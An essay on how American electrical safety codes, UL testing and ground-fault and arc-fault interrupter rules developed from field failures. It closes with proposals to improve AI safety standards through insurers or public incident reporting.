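# Can AI safety standards improve by learning from failures, as electrical codes did?

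## How electrical fires led to a code, a testing laboratory and a label

Electrical safety in the United States depends on written wiring rules, tests that products must pass, and inspectors and insurers who act on both. Insurers, engineers and city officials built this system over several decades, partly by studying fires and electrocutions and turning the lessons into checkable requirements. People disagree about whether safety standards for general-purpose AI can improve in the same way. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chat assistants and programming tools, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build them into many products.

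A field failure is a failure of a product or system in ordinary use rather than in a laboratory. The history of electrical safety standards starts with field failures that fire insurers had to pay for.

### The insurers' first rules

Insurers first worried about arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods and hot particles of carbon can drop onto whatever lies below. On 19 October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, adopted seven rules for electric lighting. Wires had to have two coats of insulation and 50% more conductivity than their lamps needed. Owners had to keep the wires for arc lights 8 inches apart and those for incandescent bulbs 2½ inches apart, and to enclose every arc lamp in a glass globe with a closed bottom. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the Board with at least three feet of the wire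 and an electrician's certificate of the current it could carry. The training publisher Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints the rules in full from a 1950 account by an insurance official.

The Board had no legal power over a building, but its members could stop insuring it. *Lectures on Fire Insurance* (Sweetland, Robinson and colleagues, 1912) quotes in full a resolution of the same day, which gave the owners of bare wires and open arc lamps ten days to alter them. If an owner did nothing, the Board would tell its members and recommend that they cancel the policy. One day later the Boston Manufacturers' Mutual, one of the "factory mutual" companies through which New England mill owners insured one another, sent out a circular on much the same points. In 1882 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted the New York rules.

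Sweetland and colleagues taught insurance students that electricity starts fires in two ways. One is overheating, when a wire carries more current than it can safely carry, or a loose joint heats up, until the insulation catches fire. A fuse guards against overload because its metal strip melts and breaks the circuit when the current rises too high, but people bypass fuses. In his lectures *Electrical Fire Hazards* (1918), Day, a New England insurance man, reported finding ten-cent pieces in fuse holders. He also described a fire that did $8,000 of damage in a building where 150-candlepower lamps had replaced 16-candlepower ones on the same wires, with strips of lead across the main fuse block.

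The other way electricity starts fires is through an arc, a discharge across a gap, which is hot enough to melt metal. A house in Boston's Back Bay had no electric lighting wires, but it caught fire when stray current jumped between a gas pipe and a water pipe in the basement, melted a hole in the gas pipe and lit the gas. Some of these failures led to outright bans. Day shows a fuse holder whose mica cover broke whenever the fuse blew, letting molten metal spray out. By 1918 inspectors had been rejecting it for years.

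### Rival codes and a "mysterious element"

Through the 1880s and into the 1890s, regional insurance boards issued their own electrical rules, which differed considerably. The electrical companies wanted a single set of rules that they would help write. William Brophy of the National Electric Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, described their first attempt in a paper to the March 1896 National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules. In August 1890 the association met fourteen insurance organisations and the main manufacturers at Cape May. They founded a joint bureau, and a committee began writing a common code. The insurers adopted the code, but the bureau's president never called another meeting. Brophy complained that from then on the insurers revised the rules without the electrical companies.

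*Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), a history of the National Board written with access to its files, describes underwriters who could not understand why their better risks, the premises of reputable merchants, were burning more than ever before. At a meeting in May 1893, one member said he believed the cause was electricity, "a mysterious element which no one is at present able to fathom", but he gave no count of electrical fires. The insurers' electrical inspectors had already held an emergency meeting in August 1892, which led to an association of inspectors and another set of national rules.

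At the 1893 meeting Daniel Heald, a former president of the Board, compared electricity with kerosene. He recalled that kerosene had also caused great fires when it was new, until insurers learned its properties and could prescribe rules for using it safely. He expected the same of electricity once insurers had gained enough experience and scientists had done enough research. His forecast is an early statement of the idea that safety rules can improve as people learn from accidents and experiments.

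### The Chicago fair and a laboratory above a fire station

That same year Chicago held the World's Columbian Exposition in temporary exhibition halls, with miles of new wiring behind façades of jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, in 1892 the fair's insurers considered refusing to cover the grounds. They worried most about the Palace of Electricity, where untried connections ran close to flammable walls. Before the fair opened, their threat led its director, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire brigade and the water supply and to accept stricter inspection than he had planned.

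The Chicago insurers also brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston who inspected wiring for that city's fire underwriters. Merrill had already urged his employers to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they had turned him down. In Chicago he followed the fire patrols around the site and examined the wiring, the exhibits and the alarm system. The insurers then wrote the policies, based at least partly on his inspections.

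*Our History*, published by UL Research Institutes, one of the laboratory's successors, records that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. Small electrical fires broke out. A fire in the Cold Storage Building killed twelve firemen, most of whom fell when a badly designed smokestack collapsed.

Manufacturers and contractors whom Merrill had met at the fair began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. He founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau with backing from insurers and some of these manufacturers. It had two employees and $350 of equipment, and it occupied the third floor of a fire patrol station. Merrill ran the first test on 24 March 1894. The bureau's early work covered arc lamps, sockets, switches and wires. In 1901 it incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories, now known as UL.

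Inspectors can use a test result only if they have a way to learn it. At first the insurers published lists. *The National Electrical Code*, an 1896 guide by Pierce and Richardson, explained the underwriters' rules to insurance inspectors. It covered a list of approved wires and then a new list that came with that year's edition. A mark on the product gives the same information to a buyer who has never seen the list. UL's mark is its initials in a circle. By 1916 the laboratory was labelling fire hose, and Brearley described the tests a hose had to go through first. They included tests of bursting pressure, stretching and warping, and chemical tests meant to keep the label off rubber that would not last.

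UL therefore began more because insurers feared a fire than because of any particular fire. The memory of the 1871 fire that destroyed much of Chicago made their fear vivid, but nobody had seen a building like the Palace of Electricity burn. The insurers could withhold coverage, which the fair could not easily do without.

### The conference of 1896

A laboratory could test a switch, but the country still had no agreed rules for installing one. On 18 and 19 March 1896, about twenty men met in New York at the invitation of the National Electric Light Association. They came from insurers, lighting companies, telegraph and telephone companies, street railways, the architects' and electrical engineers' institutes, General Electric and Westinghouse. Merrill represented the National Board.

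Each delegate received a booklet with five sets of rules printed side by side. According to the minutes, three were American (from the lighting companies, the National Board and the factory mutuals) and two were British. In the short history *125 and Counting*, Earley (2021), a former secretary of the code committee, counts five incompatible codes in the United States at the time. Cities such as Pittsburgh had also printed manuals.

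The codes disagreed, for example, on how much current a copper wire could carry. For a heavy wire of gauge 0000, the lighting companies and the factory mutuals allowed 175 amperes, and the National Board allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, the consulting engineer whose measurements underlay the tables, explained that the lower figure kept the wire from warming by more than 18 degrees Fahrenheit, while the higher one let it warm by about 25. The British Board of Trade allowed a rise of 30 degrees. Kennelly considered a wire safe from fire as long as a person could keep a bare hand closed on it, up to about 122 degrees, so all three limits were safe by his test and differed only in margin. He objected to printing a list of currents without the reason for them. When Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, asked whether the extra heat would slowly damage the insulation, Kennelly replied that he knew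 of no danger at temperatures a hand could bear.

Other rules drew on accidents. When Brophy questioned a note against building switchboards down to the floor, Merrill answered that people used the space behind them as a closet, and that oily rags and rubbish there had caused fires. Brophy reported two deaths in Massachusetts from bad insulation inside transformers, the devices that lower the voltage between the street and the house. He wished someone would devise a ready way to test that insulation.

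The delegates disagreed most sharply over what years without a fire can prove. The insurers' rules required wires in walls to run in tubes with an insulating lining. Stone complained that the cost put people off electricity, and several delegates thought plain iron pipe would do. One of them cited the Dakota, a New York building whose wiring, run in zinc tube, had given no trouble in twelve years. Merrill replied that a poor form of construction may last for years in one building, or in twenty, and still be unfit for general use. He knew of two live wires that had sat under the same metal staples for eight years, "but it is not good construction". "Our statistics", he said, showed more burn-outs from current escaping into iron pipes, metal cornices and other grounded metalwork than from any other single cause. In some cases the current had burned through a gas pipe and lit the gas.

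The delegates also decided that makers of electrical apparatus could attend and speak but could not vote on rules. General Electric's own delegate signed this arrangement. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity did not want compliance to depend on "Please, will you". He said insurers could compel compliance in some places, but others needed city ordinances. Massachusetts already required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy, who worked with Boston's wire department, had little trouble with established firms and mainly had trouble with men who did cheap work and hid it from the inspector.

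### Did the insurers circulate reports of fires?

Merrill's "statistics" imply that somebody was collecting cases. The most direct evidence is Brearley's sentence that by 1896 the National Board's Electrical Bureau "was issuing frequent illustrated reports", which underwriters studied earnestly. If these reports described particular fires, they were a form of incident reporting, meaning a regular account of failures for people who were not there. But Brearley wrote twenty years later, in a book that the Board endorsed, and the sentence omits the number of reports and what each contained. It supports the existence of a series on electrical hazards but cannot show how complete the series was.

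Merrill remarked that many of the burn-outs in his figures had involved no very great loss, so the insurers were counting small failures as well as large ones. By the winter of 1911–12 the National Fire Protection Association employed an "Editor of Fire Records", J. Albert Robinson, whom Sweetland and colleagues list among the lecturers. A few years later Day used the association's photographs to trace one fault through a hotel. A street-railway cable had touched the fire escape, and the current had travelled up to the fifth floor, melted metal wherever the contact was poor, and started small fires around the sewer pipes.

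The insurers had an advantage in gathering such cases because policyholders had to report a fire to be paid.

### The code of 1897

The conference gave the drafting to a committee of seven under Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University. All seven came from national associations of insurers, engineers, architects, lighting companies and street railways, and none from a manufacturer. Earley and a short history by PASS National both report that the draft went to about 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. Delegates of nine associations then voted unanimously to recommend the result, and the insurers published it as the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. It had 72 rules in 64 pages.

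Many of the rules leave little to judgement, since an inspector could check them with a tape measure. Outdoor wires "must be at least seven feet above the highest point of flat roofs". Power stations had to keep oily rags in approved metal cans with legs three inches high and self-closing covers. The note about switchboards was kept, but it now specified a gap of ten or twelve inches above the floor and eighteen to twenty-four below the ceiling, because a closed space there was "very liable to be used for storage of rubbish and oily waste".

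The dispute over wire ratings ended with separate columns for rubber-covered and weatherproof wire. A gauge 0000 wire could carry 210 amperes if rubber covered it and 312 if it had only a weatherproof coating. A footnote explains that the rubber-covered limit was lower because heat gradually spoils rubber, not because the insulation might ignite. Stone had been right to ask about slow damage, and the footnote gave a reason for the rule, as Kennelly had wanted, at least in this case.

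Other provisions left discretion to the local inspection department, which decided, for example, what counted as an approved case for a motor. Stations without a continuous detector for leaking current had to test their circuits at least once a day if the department required it, and keep the results for inspectors to examine. The same code still covered both installation and product design, with sixteen rules on how manufacturers should build wires and fittings.

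Pierce and Richardson had called the insurers' rules of the year before "the outcome of experience" and the result of much study and discussion. The 1897 text also drew on both experience and study. Its switchboard note was based on fires in closets, and its wire table on measurements of heat.

The National Board adopted the new code in place of its own. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which had brought a rival set of rules to the conference, printed the new code in their 1899 rule book, *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*.

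### From the insurers to the National Fire Protection Association

The insurers kept control of the text for another fourteen years. A committee of their Underwriters' National Electric Association revised it every two years from 1899. The committee invited engineers, inspectors and trade bodies to join the discussion at its meetings, but the insurers' representatives prepared the rules.

Engineers working for insurance companies founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) in 1896, the year of the New York conference, after seeing the factory mutuals reduce their losses with automatic sprinklers. The NFPA's first standard covered sprinkler installation, and later ones covered fire pumps, hoses and hydrants. The National Board paid to print these standards and gave away as many as 400,000 copies in some years.

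C. M. Goddard, who ran the insurers' electrical committee, came to think that the code belonged with the NFPA, which already wrote other fire standards and had national associations besides the insurers among its members. He arranged the transfer early in 1911. Sweetland and colleagues report that most of the old committee stayed on and that contractors, inspectors, wholesalers, lighting companies, street railways, electrical engineers, and officials from Chicago and New York City joined them. The NFPA has published the code ever since. In 1911 its members also made Merrill their president, and four presidents of UL have chaired the code committee, so the same people often tested products and wrote the wiring rules.

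### Who does what today

The work that insurers once did almost alone now falls to five parties, and a few terms recur from here on.

An installation code is a set of rules for how electricians must install equipment, including the size of wires, the distance between them and the protection they need. The NFPA writes one such code, the National Electrical Code, through consensus committees. Makers, installers, insurers, inspectors and other interests each hold a share of the seats so that no one group can dominate. The NFPA is a private body, and the code by itself has "no legal or mandatory status whatsoever", according to a 1950 account that Mike Holt Enterprises reprints. The code becomes law when a state or city adopts it.

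A product standard sets out what a product must do and the tests that show it does. UL and similar organisations write these standards for cables, circuit breakers, enclosures and hundreds of other products. Certification, or listing, is a laboratory's finding that a product meets its standard. The laboratory's mark shows that a product is certified, and factory inspections keep the certification valid. Federal workplace rules make some certification compulsory, since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified.

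A new kitchen socket involves all of these parties. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory, which tests them against the product standard and allows the mark if they pass. The electrician buys a marked socket and wires it as the code directs. A city or state inspector looks at the finished work and can refuse it. In the 1890s that inspector usually worked for an insurer, and government inspectors were rare. The insurer's remaining role is to set the premium for the building. In 1892 the National Board's president was already describing "a greatly reduced rate" as the inducement for owners who made their premises safer.

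The NFPA issues a new edition of the code every three years, which gives the committees a fixed time to consider new products and new kinds of accident. Anyone may propose a change. Earley, who was the committee's secretary for thirty years, says that it now has more than 500 members, counting alternates, and that the 2020 edition runs to 901 pages. Some of the code's growth since 1897 comes from equipment nobody had then, such as solar panels, and some from protective devices such as ground-fault and arc-fault interrupters, which cut off the current when it leaks or sparks.

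## How a field failure becomes a test requirement: ground faults and arc faults

Fuses and circuit breakers protect wires from overheating, but they do little for a person who touches a live part. On most household circuits they open only above 15 or 20 amperes, and less than a hundredth of that current can kill. An electric arc in a damaged cord may also draw too little current to trip a breaker and still set a wall on fire. Engineers dealt with these two gaps about thirty years apart, each time with a new device, a product standard to test it and a clause in the National Electrical Code.

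### How much current a body can survive

A ground fault is an unintended path for current from a live part to the earth. The path can run through a person, such as someone holding a faulty metal drill while standing on wet soil. *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* (National Bureau of Standards, 1976) uses 500 ohms as the lowest likely resistance of a body between hand and foot. At that resistance, a 120-volt circuit can push at most 120/500 = 0.24 amperes, or 240 milliamperes, through the person. Dry skin usually keeps the current much lower.

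Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, measured over 25 years how much current people can bear. He tested 134 men and 28 women, according to *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), a column in *Electronics World*. The volunteers held a wire while he raised the current until they could no longer open their hands. Dalziel used the term "let-go current" for the highest current at which a person can still release the wire. He put the reasonably safe limit at 9 milliamperes for men and 6 for women, but could not get reliable values for children. Slightly above the let-go current, the chest muscles may contract and stop the victim's breathing, which can kill within minutes unless someone cuts the power.

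Larger currents can cause ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering in which the heart pumps no blood and from which it rarely recovers on its own. Researchers could not test this on people, so they shocked animals and scaled the results by body weight. Dalziel concluded that a healthy adult is unlikely to fibrillate if the current in milliamperes stays below 116/√T, where T is the length of the shock in seconds. The limit is therefore 116 milliamperes for a one-second shock and about 367 for a tenth of a second. This means a device can save a life by cutting a shock short, even if it cannot prevent the shock.

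A ground-fault circuit interrupter works by comparing two currents. In a circuit without a fault, all the current that flows to an appliance on one wire returns on the other. Both wires pass through a small transformer inside the interrupter, where their magnetic effects cancel. If some of the current returns through a person and the ground instead, the effects no longer cancel, and the difference produces a voltage in another winding. An electronic circuit detects this voltage and opens a switch. The person usually still feels the shock. The interrupter doesn't protect someone who touches both wires at once, because the current through that person returns on the second wire and the two currents stay equal.

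Power companies had used ground-fault detection on high-voltage lines since the 1920s. A breaker that opened at 200 amperes of ordinary current might open at 20 to 40 amperes of leakage. German engineers later lowered the leakage threshold to about half an ampere for industrial equipment, and French and Austrian engineers lowered it to 25 to 30 milliamperes around 1960. The American version of 1962 used transistors and tripped at 5 milliamperes, below Dalziel's let-go limit for both women and men.

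### The trip rule in UL 943

UL wrote a product standard for the new device, UL 943, and had an edition in print by December 1972. Its central rule limits how long an interrupter may take to trip. Schneider Electric's *How fast will a QO GFI and HOM GFI trip*, a manufacturer's support page, gives the current form. For a leak of I milliamperes, where I lies between 6 and 264, the longest permitted time in seconds is

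T = (20/I)^1.43

| Current leaking to ground | Longest time the rule allows |
|---|---|
| 6 mA | 5.6 s |
| 20 mA | 1.0 s |
| 100 mA | 0.10 s |
| 240 mA | 0.029 s |
| 264 mA | 0.025 s |

At 6 milliamperes, the rule allows (20/6)^1.43, or about 5.6 seconds, to cut off the current. That is a long time to hold a live wire, but most adults can let go at that current. At 240 milliamperes, the worst case for a 120-volt circuit, the rule allows about an eighth of the time that Dalziel's formula gives for an adult. UL's analysis of data on animals and adults indicated that this stricter curve would also protect a two-year-old child.

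Real devices can trip much faster than the rule requires. One participant in the electricians' forum thread *Remember that a UL label does not ensure safety* mentioned six to eight household interrupters that tripped in 28 milliseconds at 7.5 milliamperes, a current at which the rule allows about four seconds.

An interrupter must also not trip when nothing is wrong. Wires and appliances always leak a little current, and the leaks on one circuit add up. At federal hearings in the 1970s, some people complained of devices that tripped at 2.5 milliamperes or less. The distributor Lumen gives a trip level of 4 to 6 milliamperes for a Siemens breaker sold today, which leaves room for some ordinary leakage. UL 943 includes tests for resistance to false tripping, corrosion, endurance, and ground faults of high and low resistance. Each device also needs a test button, which creates a small ground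 fault inside it.

UL also tested the devices outside the laboratory, placing 100 of them around the country for eighteen months and publishing the results in March 1972. The devices tripped 82 times. Ground faults seemed to explain 46 of the trips and electrical storms 26, and the other ten had no clear cause, so more than two in five trips were probably false alarms. In a separate experiment, Archer Gordon of Statham Instruments gave anaesthetised dogs 2,400 shocks through commercial 5-milliampere interrupters. None of the 1,600 shocks from paw to paw caused fibrillation, but 36 of the 800 across the chest did. Dalziel discounted these 36 because human accidents rarely send current straight across the chest.

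Other countries accepted less protection to reduce unnecessary trips. In South Africa, suppliers had to withdraw 5-milliampere devices because they tripped too often, and the country's standards bureau settled on 20 milliamperes after a three-year study. The U.S. National Bureau of Standards reported that France had good experience with 40,000 devices set at 30 milliamperes. A 20-milliampere device does not trip at a steady 15 milliamperes, a current at which many adults cannot let go of the wire. Dalziel's measurements could help regulators choose a trip level, but they still had to decide how many unnecessary trips to accept for the extra protection.

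### From swimming pools to kitchens

The installation code determines where builders must put interrupters, and UL 943 covers how the devices must behave. The 1968 code only recommended interrupters for outlets beside swimming pools. The 1971 edition required them for outlets 10 to 15 feet from a pool and, from 1 January 1973, for outdoor outlets at new homes. Some histories therefore date the outdoor rule to 1971 and others to 1973.

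The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household product safety, uses the later date. It lists outdoor outlets in 1973, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978, some kitchen outlets in 1987, and unfinished basements and crawl spaces in 1990.

Some of the evidence on deaths came from press clippings, which A. W. Smoot of UL summarized for the code panel. They covered 243 shock accidents in homes, 200 of them fatal. Sixty-two of the deaths happened outdoors and 29 in bathrooms. By the study's estimate, interrupters could have prevented up to 81% of the 200 deaths. Effective grounding, in which an extra wire carries stray current safely away from the appliance, could have prevented 64%.

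McConnaughey (1978), in *An Economic Analysis of Building Code Impacts*, warned that the newspaper clippings were not a statistical sample. They reported almost five deaths for every injury, whereas California's records for construction sites showed about 80 injuries for every death. Newspapers had probably not reported most nonfatal injuries.

Builders and employers disputed the need for ground-fault interrupters. One count submitted to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration listed 52 deaths on construction sites between January 1970 and September 1974 that interrupters could have prevented. Opponents cited the records of a New York City employers' insurance plan, which covered about 22 million working hours a year and reported no such accident. A homebuilders' representative said that televisions, refrigerators, damp air and long cables tripped the interrupters, and predicted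 that many homeowners would disable them.

Some of these objections succeeded. In July 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration postponed enforcement of the code's rule for construction sites. The 1975 code dropped an earlier suggestion to use interrupters at marinas, apparently because boats normally leak current.

### The cost of each life saved

McConnaughey, an economist at the National Bureau of Standards, worked out what the 1975 requirement for outdoor and bathroom outlets would cost for each death it prevented. He started from about 290 deaths a year from electric shock in American homes. A year's new homes made up 2.4% of the housing stock, and 45.5% of the deaths in the clippings had happened outdoors or in bathrooms. He assumed that interrupters would prevent 38.5% of those deaths beyond the ones that grounding already prevented. The product is the number of lives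 saved each year by the devices in one year's new homes:

290 × 0.024 × 0.455 × 0.385 ≈ 1.2

Over an assumed life of twenty years, the devices would save about 24 people. They cost $53 per home to install, or $92 million in total, and their electricity added nearly $5 million. Each life saved therefore cost nearly $4 million. More favourable assumptions lowered the estimate to $2.5 million, and less favourable ones raised it to $6.9 million. McConnaughey had little information about how long the devices would last, and assuming fifteen years instead of twenty raised the least favourable estimate to $9.2 million.

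The devices later became much cheaper. In 1975 a contractor paid about $25 for one built into a circuit breaker. In 2003 Karels reported in *Economic Considerations*, a CPSC memo, that shops commonly sold outlets with a built-in interrupter for about $6, or $5 more than an ordinary outlet. UL estimated in 1982 that the devices would last about 40 years.

Karels considered adding protection to ten more circuits in each new home, at a cost of $50 per home. He expected this to prevent 75 to 88 deaths a year once every home had it, and he valued each life at $5 million. With future benefits discounted at 3% a year, the benefit was $86 to $100 per household. At 7%, it was $49.50 to $58, roughly equal to the cost.

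### Fires from arcs

An arc fault is an unintended electrical arc, for example at a break in a wire. It can exceed 10,000 degrees Fahrenheit and throw burning particles onto wood or insulation. *Stopping Fires before They Start*, a case study from the American National Standards Institute, cites Consumer Product Safety Commission figures of more than 40,000 home fires a year linked to arc faults and similar electrical problems. These fires killed over 350 people a year and injured 1,400.

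In 1992 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency with national fire statistics, asked the electrical industry to make a protective device a priority. A century earlier, the pressure had come from insurers, who paid for fire damage.

The circuit-breaker makers in the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, took up the request in the mid-1990s. John Young of Siemens wrote a rough draft of a standard, modelled on the one for ground-fault interrupters, and a task force met regularly for two years to develop it. Makers of fuses, cords, panels and conduit then contributed to the text. The association sent its draft to UL in October 1997. UL set up an advisory group with manufacturers and other interested parties in 1998 and published the first edition of the product standard, UL 1699, in February 1999.

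Arc faults are harder to detect than ground faults. A ground-fault interrupter can compare two currents and trip at a fixed difference, but an arc-fault interrupter has to analyse the pattern of the current to distinguish dangerous arcs from the small, harmless ones that ordinary switches and some motors produce. New tests had to be developed for UL 1699 to cover this.

The NFPA received proposals to require the device while this work was still going on. The 1999 code required arc-fault interrupters on bedroom circuits in new homes from 1 January 2002, almost ten years after the CPSC's request. The 2005 edition called for a switch by 2008 to a more capable type that detects both arcs between two wires and arcs across a break in one wire. The 2008 edition added living rooms, dining rooms, hallways and similar rooms.

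The evidence for the size of the problem was better than the evidence for the remedy. King (2003), the CPSC's chief engineer for electrical and fire safety, reported in *CPSC Staff Proposals for the National Electrical Code* that fires in home wiring caused an average of 326 deaths, 1,481 injuries and $646 million in property losses a year from 1990 to 1998. His staff wanted to add arc-fault interrupters to older homes whenever an owner replaced the electrical panel. They believed the devices would address half of the fires, at a cost of $150 to $200 for ten. Half of 326 is 163 deaths a year, about twice as many as Karels expected wider ground-fault protection to prevent.

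The 50% figure was an engineering judgement. The bedroom rule had been in force for little more than a year and applied only to new homes, so it could hardly have affected national fire statistics yet. ANSI lists many organisations that support the devices but gives no figure for fires prevented.

### How a proposal becomes law

All proposals for an edition of the code must arrive by the same deadline. The consensus committee is divided into panels, each responsible for certain parts of the text. A panel discusses the proposals and votes by written ballot, and a change needs two-thirds of the votes. The NFPA publishes the result as a first draft, and anyone may comment on it. The panel considers the comments and votes again on a second draft. NFPA members can challenge the outcome at a technical meeting. The NFPA's Standards Council then hears any appeals and issues the new edition.

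The CPSC staff had to follow the same process as everyone else. They presented their proposals for the 2005 edition in person in January 2003, and King reported in March that the committee was voting on them.

States and cities then decide whether to adopt the new edition, sometimes with amendments. UL revises its product standards separately, through its own panels. Cheit (1990) notes in *Setting Safety Standards* that cities often write these standards into building codes, which can make them law. New installation rules generally don't apply to existing buildings. The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), citing the CPSC, reports that half of American homes predate ground-fault interrupters and that 43 million homes may have none.

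When a danger can't wait for the next edition of the code, the NFPA can use a tentative interim amendment. The proposer has to explain why the change is urgent, and the NFPA invites public comment. The Standards Council can then issue the amendment if three-quarters of the panel's voting members agree that the change is technically sound and three-quarters agree that the matter is an emergency. The amendment also becomes a proposal for the next edition, where it goes through the full process.

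### When the safety device fails

A ground-fault interrupter can fail without any sign, because the outlet may keep supplying power. UL's instructions therefore told owners to press the test button every month. In 1976, the National Bureau of Standards already doubted that anyone could enforce monthly testing in homes.

In January 2001 the manufacturers' association reported that a significant percentage of the installed interrupters in a nationwide survey did not work. According to CPSC staff, the main causes were power surges, which damaged the electronics, and corrosion from damp. Installers had also often reversed the incoming and outgoing wires, which left people at that outlet without protection. The staff asked for changes to UL 943. *Certification of Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters Manufactured for the U.S. Market* (McLaurin, 2003), a letter to manufacturers and members of UL's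 panel, describes the CPSC's work with UL and the industry on these failures.

CPSC staff then asked for a device that would test itself. According to CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)*, they met manufacturers in 2005 and argued that an interrupter should supply no power if it can no longer protect anyone. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 943* (2016) extended automatic self-monitoring to every type of interrupter, forty years after the National Bureau of Standards had questioned the monthly test.

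False tripping has also returned. UL Solutions, the laboratory's commercial arm, describes a growing number of reports of household appliances tripping ground-fault interrupters. It tested a washing machine, a refrigerator and a portable air conditioner. One task group is now working on the appliance leakage standard and another on UL 943.

### Deaths before and after

Electrocutions in the United States fell from an average of 1,101 a year in 1971–1980 to 249 a year in 2011–2023, according to ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*. ESFI, which has industry backing, estimates that there would be about seven times as many deaths without the interrupters.

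The totals cannot support such a large effect because they include people who died at work or touched power lines, most of whom an interrupter in a house could not have saved. ESFI links 491 of the 1,101 yearly deaths in the 1970s to consumer products. Even if household interrupters had since prevented all of those, they would account for only 491 of the 852 fewer deaths a year.

McConnaughey's figures imply a much smaller effect. If protecting the outdoor and bathroom outlets in each year's new homes saves 1.2 lives a year, then after twenty years of building it would save about 24 lives a year. Later rules covered more outlets, so the full effect is probably larger, but other protections improved over the same decades. Only about 15% of homes built before 1970 had outlets for a grounded plug, but builders now install them as standard. Manufacturers also reduced the current that appliances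 leak.

Chowdhury (2004), in *2001 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, found that total electrocutions fell by 35% between 1991 and 2001, from 630 to 411, while those involving consumer products fell by 28%, from 250 to 180. If household interrupters were the main cause of the decline, electrocutions involving consumer products would probably have fallen by a larger percentage than the total. But a 1999 change in how death certificates were coded may have added some consumer-product cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

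The CPSC also changed how it counted electrocutions, so the earlier and later estimates in the longer series aren't comparable. Its staff used to have access to fewer than half of the relevant death certificates, and they assumed that any electrocution at a home, on a farm or in a recreational area involved a consumer product. Once staff could read nearly all the certificates, Hnatov (2009), in *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, cut the estimate for 2002 from 180 to 60 and for 2003 from 160 to 60. ESFI's claim of a 93% drop in consumer-product electrocutions between 1975 and 2020 spans this change of method.

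The revision also weakens Karels's case for wider protection, which relied on the old method's count of 196 deaths a year. If two-thirds of those deaths were excluded, the benefit at a 3% discount rate would be about $30 per household, against a cost of $50. The benefit may be higher, because the new count leaves out some deaths that an interrupter might have prevented, such as those from direct contact with household wiring.

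Deaths fell at first but later rose. Hanway, Massie and Seebruck (2023), in *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products*, estimated 50 to 70 deaths a year for 2011–2017 and about 100 a year for 2018–2020. Much of the increase came from fractal wood burning, a craft in which people use high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood, often with parts from a microwave oven. The first two reported deaths were in 2016, and in 2018–2020 a third of all reports mentioned the practice. A microwave's transformer separates the high-voltage circuit from the house wiring, so an interrupter at the outlet would usually have no leak to detect.

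### What made these failures testable

Both hazards caused harm that officials could count. An electrocution results in a death certificate, and the CPSC buys death certificates from all fifty states. Its files also include news reports, consumer complaints and some near misses. The counts were rough, as the 2009 revision showed, but they were good enough to show that people were dying in bathrooms and because of home wiring.

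Investigators also knew the physical cause. Current through the body can stop the breathing or the heart, and an arc can ignite whatever is near it. These mechanisms do not depend on the brand of appliance or how its owner meant to use it, so one device could protect against faults in thousands of products, including some not yet designed.

Ground faults also had a stable threshold. Human bodies respond to current as they did in Dalziel's laboratory, so a limit based on his measurements does not go out of date, even though countries chose different trip levels. Arc faults fit this condition less well. An arc produces heat just as predictably, but the device has to recognise a pattern rather than check the current against a single number, and the code's early requirement did not call for a type that detects both kinds of arc.

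Finally, engineers could build a device and test it without putting anyone at risk. A laboratory can create a leak of exactly 6 milliamperes and check whether the interrupter trips within 5.6 seconds. Another laboratory should get the same result if it repeats the test.

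## Two proposals for doing the same with AI: through insurers, or through public reporting

In the 1890s, insurers learned about electrical fires from policyholders' claims. By the 1970s, federal officials were counting deaths from electric shock. People who want AI standards to improve in a similar way have proposed both methods.

Some would start with insurers, who lose money when a client's AI system fails and so have a reason to pay for standards, audits and research. Others doubt that companies will share their failures, and want government to require reports, protect the people who file them and investigate the worst cases independently.

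### The case for insurers

Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city was growing fast and its wooden houses stood close together. Owners could not judge their risk of fire, and neighbours bore part of the losses when a fire spread. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit the insurer with encouraging brick construction, spreading advice on fire prevention and improving firefighters' equipment. They think insurers can do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI systems, and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have a commercial interest in the idea.

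They argue that an insurer profits from knowing which safeguards prevent losses, because it gains customers as a technology spreads and pays out when policyholders' systems fail. To learn which safeguards work and to reduce losses, they write, insurers set standards and enforce them, pay for safety research, and base premiums on audit results. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, writes that an insurer can put pressure on a client by making a safety standard a condition of cover, charging less for safer practice, inspecting or monitoring the client, and refusing to pay a claim if the client broke the rules.

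Customers add to the pressure. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Smaller companies can't credibly promise to cover such costs, so some have bought insurance. Trout and colleagues conclude that a small company needs insurance to win large contracts, and safeguards to get insurance. The copyright promises show that AI companies compete over who will bear a loss. They are weaker evidence that the products became safer, since a rich company can make the same promise and pay the claims without changing its product.

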